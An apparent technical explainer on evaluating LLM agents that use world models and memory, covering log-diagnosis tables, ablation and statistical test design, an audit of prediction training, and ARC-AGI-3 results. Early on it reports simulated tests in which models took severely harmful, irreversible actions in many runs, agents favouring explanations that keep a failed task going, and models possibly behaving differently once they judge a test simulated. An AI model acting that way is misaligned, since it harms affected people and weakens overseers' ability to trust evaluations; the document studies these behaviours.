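An agent may follow a rule much less reliably if the rule appears only at the top of a long input, so a program can restate it just before any action that the agent can't undo.

Giving the agent an honest way to give up also helped. The internal research model's original target had shut down partway through the model's task. When new instructions let the model end a broken task without a penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of finding that the target was gone. Without that option, an agent has a reason to prefer any explanation that lets the task continue.

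Newer models do better. Anthropic scored biased reasoning in 12 test scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Because the tests are simulated, which is hard to avoid, a model that concludes its surroundings are simulated is right. The results may therefore not predict what it would do when that conclusion is wrong.

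### Symptoms, causes and checks

| What the log shows | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely calls an accurate simulator, or calls it and does something else | It can't judge when to simulate or how to use the result | Run the same tasks with the simulator hidden, and compare simulated actions with real ones |
| Success falls when the agent must simulate, and episodes end at the step limit | Simulations use up the turns for acting | Count the real moves, then rerun without counting simulations |
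| One claim returns in goals and summaries with no observation behind it | A false belief in memory | Trace it to its first entry, delete it and rerun from a saved point |
| Chosen actions do worse than the simulator's general accuracy suggests | The planner selects the simulator's errors | Score predictions separately for chosen and rejected actions |
| The simulator confirms every guess | The agent's request describes the result it expects | Request the opposite result |
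| Few different situations and actions over many steps | A loop, from too little history or too much | Count the distinct pairs, then rerun with a shorter and a fuller history |
| An action that used to work fails repeatedly after a certain point | A stale memory | Rerun without the record |
| Each surprise gets a new explanation that protects the same belief | The agent is explaining evidence away | Show each observation to a fresh copy of the model without the history |

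## Testing whether an agent is reliable

A log can show why an agent failed once, but it takes many runs to find out how often the agent fails and whether it succeeds because of its world model and memory. Suppose the kitchen agent completes 66 percent of its chores. The world model may be the reason, but the backbone might have done as well alone, the extra thinking before each action might have helped regardless of the predictions, or the result might have been luck.

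### A test procedure

The builder first needs several versions of the agent with the same backbone, tasks and budget:

| Version | What changes | What its gap from the full agent measures |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | The agent acts on its history and memory alone | The value of predictions |
| No memory | The builder empties the records before every task | The value of lessons from earlier tasks |
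| Frozen world model | Predictions continue, but mismatches never change them | The value of learning from mismatches |
| Scrambled predictions | The agent reads predictions that belong to other situations | The value of what the predictions contain, apart from the effect of reading and thinking more |

An agent without a world model uses fewer tokens, so for a fair test the builder should let it use as many as the full agent, for example by proposing more actions. If the full agent has both a world model and a memory, the builder should also test a version with neither, because the two can supply the same information.

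The test then has seven parts:

1. Score the predictions separately from task success, on a fixed set of recorded transitions that no version has trained on. Scores from each version's own episodes are not comparable, because an agent that explores further meets different situations.
2. Run every version on the same tasks, several times per task, and keep the results for each task as well as the average.
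3. Include environments that the agent has never seen.
4. Change a rule partway through without telling the agent. Report success before and after the change separately, with the number of episodes the agent needed to recover.
5. Count real actions, simulated actions, tokens, time and money.
6. Record the agent's draft action, the prediction it read and its final action.
7. Have a program grade the final state of the environment, and ignore the agent's own account of how it did.

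Keeping test attempts independent is easy to get wrong. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained and tested a web agent on VisualWebArena, whose tasks include many variants of one template, such as the same question about different products. They kept all variants of a template together in either the training set or the test set. They also dropped tasks that place orders or publish posts, because one attempt would change the site for the next. These choices kept the attempts independent, but dropping those tasks removed the actions for which prediction would be most useful. Testing those actions requires a copy of the site that resets after every attempt.

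A model may have seen a public environment in its training data, so the test should include some environments whose rules the builder invented or kept private.

The useful measure of cost is the price of each additional success. If the plain agent completes 60 percent of tasks at $1 per task and the full agent completes 66 percent at $3 per task, then over 100 tasks the full agent costs $200 more and completes six more tasks, or about $33 per additional success.

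The sixth part sets an upper limit on the predictions' effect on the success rate. If they changed an action in only 10 percent of episodes, they can't have changed the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, unless they stayed in the input and influenced later steps. If the builder has a copy of the environment, the more direct check is to restore its state at the moment of decision, run the draft action and the final action from there, and compare how often each leads to success.

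Reading logs matters most when scores are too low to tell agents apart. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff read 160 replays of puzzle games alongside the models' reasoning. The two models had scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent, and readers can learn almost nothing from those scores about where each model went wrong.

### How much a score varies by chance

If an agent attempts $n$ tasks once each and completes a share $p$ of them, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

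$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An agent that scores 66 percent on ALFWorld's 134 tasks has a margin of error of 8 points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 74 percent. The margin on the difference between two such agents is about 11 points. Several published gaps, including some of EvoBelief's leads over WorldEvolver, are only 4 to 6 points. A builder who compared two agents on separate samples would need about 1,450 tasks for each agent to detect a true gap of 5 points four times out of five.

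Comparing the agents task by task can reveal more than comparing their averages, even with the same data. McNemar's test uses only the tasks where one agent succeeded and the other failed. If the agents are equally good, each such task is as likely to favour one as the other. Suppose agent A completes 88 of the 134 tasks and agent B completes 82. If they differ on only six tasks, all won by A, equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven 3 percent of the time. If they differ on 30 tasks, with 18 won by A and 12 by B, the figure is 36 percent. The averages are the same in both cases, so readers of a paper that reports only averages can't tell which case applies.

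Choosing the best of several runs creates apparent differences between equally good agents. If ten versions of an agent each have a true success rate of 66 percent and are run once on 134 tasks, the best score will average about 72 percent. The builder should therefore pick a version on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

Repeating each task measures how consistent an agent is. Two agents can both score 75 percent with one attempt per task but differ in consistency. An agent with a 75 percent chance of success on every task succeeds on eight independent attempts in a row only about 10 percent of the time ($0.75^8$). An agent that always completes three-quarters of the tasks and never completes the rest succeeds eight times in a row on 75 percent of the tasks.

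Some papers instead report the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, written pass@$k$. For the agent with a 75 percent chance on every task, pass@8 is above 99.99 percent. This measure is useful when a program can check the attempts and keep a good one, but not when someone needs a single order cancelled correctly. Eight successes in a row are not strong evidence of reliability, since an agent that fails 30 percent of the time would achieve them in about one of every 17 sets of eight attempts. Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent or more, at 95 percent confidence, takes 59 attempts without a failure.

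### An audit of world-model training

Training an agent to predict observations often makes it better at tasks. For example, the Qwen team's warm-up raised an agent's scores on seven benchmarks, but the experiment had no matched control. In September 2026, Che and colleagues tested whether such gains come from better prediction.

Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B. In training, it received a task, the history, the current observation and an action that another agent had already taken, and it had to reason and then write the next observation. At no point did it practise choosing actions. The training set for each environment, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, had 20,000 recorded transitions. The model wrote eight predictions for each, and the reinforcement-learning method GRPO made the rewarded ones more likely. Che and colleagues compared four conditions:

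- **Untrained:** the original model.
- **True targets:** a prediction earned a reward of 1 if its meaning, measured by a text-embedding model, was close enough to the real next observation, and 0 otherwise.
- **Mismatched targets:** the same, except that each real observation came from a different transition. The model might have to predict an open fridge after cleaning a mug.
- **Coin flip:** each prediction earned 0 or 1 at random.

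To measure prediction, Che and colleagues used 1,200 transitions from outside the training episodes. A second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, read the task, the observation, the action, the real result and the prediction, and ruled whether the prediction got the effect of the action right, whatever its wording. To measure action, each trained model attempted every task 64 times. These are the ALFWorld results when the prompt listed the permitted actions:

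| Condition | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Steps spent repeating a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| True targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 2.1% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 1.9% |

Training on true observations more than tripled the success rate, but the other two conditions suggest that little of this gain came from learning to predict. The model trained on mismatched targets kept 89 percent of the gain, although it predicted far worse than the untrained model, and the coin flip alone produced 73 percent of it. Prediction accuracy was 30 points higher with true targets than with mismatched ones, but the success rate was less than 3 points higher.

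True targets raised the agent's success rate on a given attempt by 7 points over the coin flip, but this lead disappeared as the number of attempts grew. Consistency stayed poor throughout. Even on tasks it solved at least once, the model with true targets failed more than half of its attempts on average.

When the prompt described the action format but didn't list the permitted actions, the model with true targets did worse than either control. It solved 52.9 percent of tasks at least once, compared with 70.8 percent for mismatched targets and 74.1 percent for the coin flip. It also issued more actions that failed. In ScienceWorld, true targets raised correct predictions to 71.7 percent, while mismatched targets lowered them to 10.1 percent. Yet the model with true targets solved 23 of 200 tasks at least once, and the model with mismatched targets solved 29. All the models succeeded on fewer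 than 2 percent of single attempts in ScienceWorld, so these results are weak evidence about useful agents.

Che and colleagues repeated the ALFWorld comparison with the self-distillation procedure from COMAP, in which a teacher model sees the next observation and a student model learns to match the teacher's word probabilities. The single-attempt success rate was 29.3 percent with true observations and 26.7 percent with mismatched ones.

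#### What the training changed

Che and colleagues looked for the source of the gains by comparing the models at 710 fixed decision points. The model with true targets had learned something about the environment, since it favoured the real next observation over a false one much more strongly than the model with mismatched targets did. But after reasoning in full, these two models chose similar actions, which were very different from the untrained model's.

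All the trained models weighed more alternatives, and they more often mentioned objects they had seen and changed their minds. With listed actions, the share of steps on which the model considered rival actions rose from 7.7 percent to 12.7 percent in the coin-flip condition. These percentages come from a language model's labels. People reviewed 60 steps that it had marked as a change of mind and confirmed 40.

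It is still unclear why a random reward has this effect. The GRPO training included a small bonus for varied output, which might encourage a model to consider more options, but distillation led to similar changes without such a bonus. Shuffling the rewards within each group of eight predictions, which broke the link between a prediction and its reward, cut single-attempt success from 37.3 to 28.4 percent with true targets and from 34.6 to 31.7 percent with mismatched ones. Rewarding a prediction for resembling any real observation may teach the model something about the form of the environment's text.

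On VisualWebArena, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with coin flips only. Given 64 attempts at each of 201 tasks, the model solved 80 at least once, compared with 70 before training. The abstract reports a 14.3 percent rise, which is relative to the untrained model; the rise is 5 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur 4 percent of the time, according to a McNemar test. Success on a single attempt rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 percent. Che and colleagues did not train a version on true observations, so this experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped further.

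The audit also has limits. Its models are small and old, and the untrained one failed to carry out a valid action on 63 percent of its ALFWorld steps, so any training that made its output more orderly could have helped a great deal. Sixty-four attempts per task make each score precise for one trained model, but another training run could produce a somewhat different model. The paper that introduced the method reported 32.6 percent for true targets, plus or minus 2.1 over three runs, so the gap between true and mismatched targets is about the size of that variation. The audit tested prediction only as a training exercise, and did not test simulators that an agent consults before acting, which add information to the agent's input.

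### ARC-AGI-3 and the strongest current models

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games released in March 2026, is the clearest test so far of whether the strongest models can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions at each step. The agent gets no explanation of what the cells represent, what the actions do or how to win. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100 percent only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as they did.

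The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests models in two harnesses. In the standard one, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The table gives the main results:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
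| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The Opus 5 figure is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the December scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two columns compare the same model with different amounts of memory. At the "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 54.8 to 99.9 percent, while the cost fell from $40,705 to $18,817, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every reasoning setting, including "none".

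OpenAI had made this point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it kept its reasoning and condensed old context. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that the official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard harness is the better way to rank backbones, but a builder who wants to know how an agent will perform should test it with the memory it will have in use.

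#### What successful entries used

GPT-6 Astra received no separate world model and wrote its own. Its notes recorded object positions, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans, in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was an ordered plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. With the adapter, at its "max" setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

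In another harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what it observed. It thus built the loop of predicting, comparing and correcting described in earlier sections while it played.

Many other successful entries made the loop compulsory. Schema, Zeng and colleagues' harness, requires the model to write each game's rules as a program, test the program on the recorded history and plan inside it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists similar agents. Retrodict, which scored 99.9 percent at a cost of $654, requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes a real action based on it. baseline1 scored 99.0 percent for $400 by planning through a Python program that it had checked. But DreamTeam,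 which also builds and revises an executable world model, scored 38.1 percent and cost $18,000. The leaderboard doesn't hold the backbone constant, so we can't tell from these entries how much the programs contributed.

These scores are self-reported and come from the public games, which builders can study in advance. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public set and 7.8 percent on the semi-private set. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the higher score. If an agent scored 100 on a game half the time and 0 otherwise, this rule would raise its expected score from 50 to 75 even if the stronger model or setting were no better on average.

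The Kaggle competition, in which open models run on limited hardware without internet access, produced evidence for simpler designs. ARC Prize gave first place in an interim round that ended on June 30, 2026, to The Duck, an agent from Tufa Labs. It writes and runs Python as it plays, and drops its oldest messages when its input fills up. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model perform worse. The third-place entry could generate several actions and judge between them, but its best run had those features switched off. Tufa Labs later won the final competition with a score of 72.56 percent.

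*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading Kaggle agent, which tests ideas about the rules in short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, and its weights stay fixed during the test games. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to a combination of many design, inference and training choices. Of the agents here, it comes closest to EvoBelief's separate records of supported and refuted hypotheses, but it does not use hand-written code for each game as EvoBelief does.

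### Which claims rest on which tests

Few of the claims about world models and memory come from the settings in which people would most want to rely on them:

| Setting | Claims that rest on it | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Text games and small simulators | Stored transitions and tested rules improve predictions and often success; training on prediction helps for other reasons too | Up to GPT-5.5, mostly weaker |
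| Copies of websites and office software | Predictions help to rank clicks; a separate copy is a good place to test rules | GPT-4o for ranking clicks; GLM-5.3-Flash and others for testing rules |
| Live websites | One-step lookahead and training on simulated sessions help a little | Qwen3-VL-Plus and Llama-3.3-70B |
| Simulated buildings | A short, well-chosen record works about as well as a full history or better, and uses fewer tokens | Up to Gemini 3.7 Flash |
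| Physical robots | Untrained navigators with memory work in real rooms | Up to GPT-5.5 |
| Puzzle games without instructions | Keeping the model's reasoning between steps greatly improves scores; models write their own world models | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 |

Sample sizes matter as much as the settings. On live websites, WAC's lead over ReAct was 10 tasks out of 300, which is well within the margin of error. AgenticNav's robot test had only 35 episodes, so its success rate has a margin of error of about 17 points, but its 31-point lead over SmartWay is too large to attribute to chance.

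### Does a strong backbone need a separate world model?

Those who think not can point first to the shrinking gains. WorldMind added 8 points on household tasks with GPT-4.1-mini and less than 1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which fits the earlier calculation about when to follow a simulator. Qian's experiments fit it too, since agents often did no better even with a perfect simulator. They can also point to GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed ARC-AGI-3 using only its own reasoning and memory. Tufa Labs' experience with hand-built tools suggests that extra components can also hinder a model, and the audit removes part of the evidence for training agents to predict.

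The same games also support the opposite argument. GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules, tracked the state and, when it had a sandbox, wrote programs to simulate what would happen next. The better backbone built the world model itself, so the agent still used one. Programs can also do some tasks faster and more reliably than a language model's reasoning, such as searching thousands of move sequences without arithmetic errors.

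Weaker backbones gained a great deal from working this way. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games in the official harness and 95.4 percent with Schema. Memory and the reruns explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. By September, though, GPT-6 Astra could reach nearly 100 percent on the semi-private games without such a harness. A harness built for one model may therefore be unnecessary for the next, though it may still let a cheaper model do the job.

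The harder objection concerns environments outside games. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* lists four drawbacks of learning directly from the real environment: trials are slow and expensive, some can't be undone, feedback comes only after the action, and real settings are hard to duplicate for parallel practice. It therefore judges a stand-in for the environment by how much it helps the agent, and warns that a confidently wrong one can be worse than none. A stronger backbone needs fewer trials, but it still can't undo an irreversible action such as deleting a file. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test agents under these conditions because, as ARC Prize acknowledges, its games are deterministic and closed-ended, and a wrong move does little more than lower the player's efficiency.

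Much of the disagreement is over what "separate" means. The evidence is weak for adding a second language model to predict results when the agent's own model is at least as good, because the two will share many errors. It is stronger for a program that the agent writes and checks against its record, or for an exact copy of the environment in which it can try an action safely. Unlike the agent's own reasoning, both give it results that don't depend on its beliefs.

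To settle whether a world model helps, an experiment would give one of the strongest current models tasks with irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions, in a resettable copy of the real system. One version of the agent would have a world model, and the other would spend the same number of tokens on reasoning and harmless look-ups. Both would attempt each task many times, with a paired comparison of the results. MCP-Cosmos came close to this design but did not cover irreversible actions. Until someone runs this experiment, a builder can repeat the control without the world model each time the backbone changes, and remove the world model when it no longer improves results.
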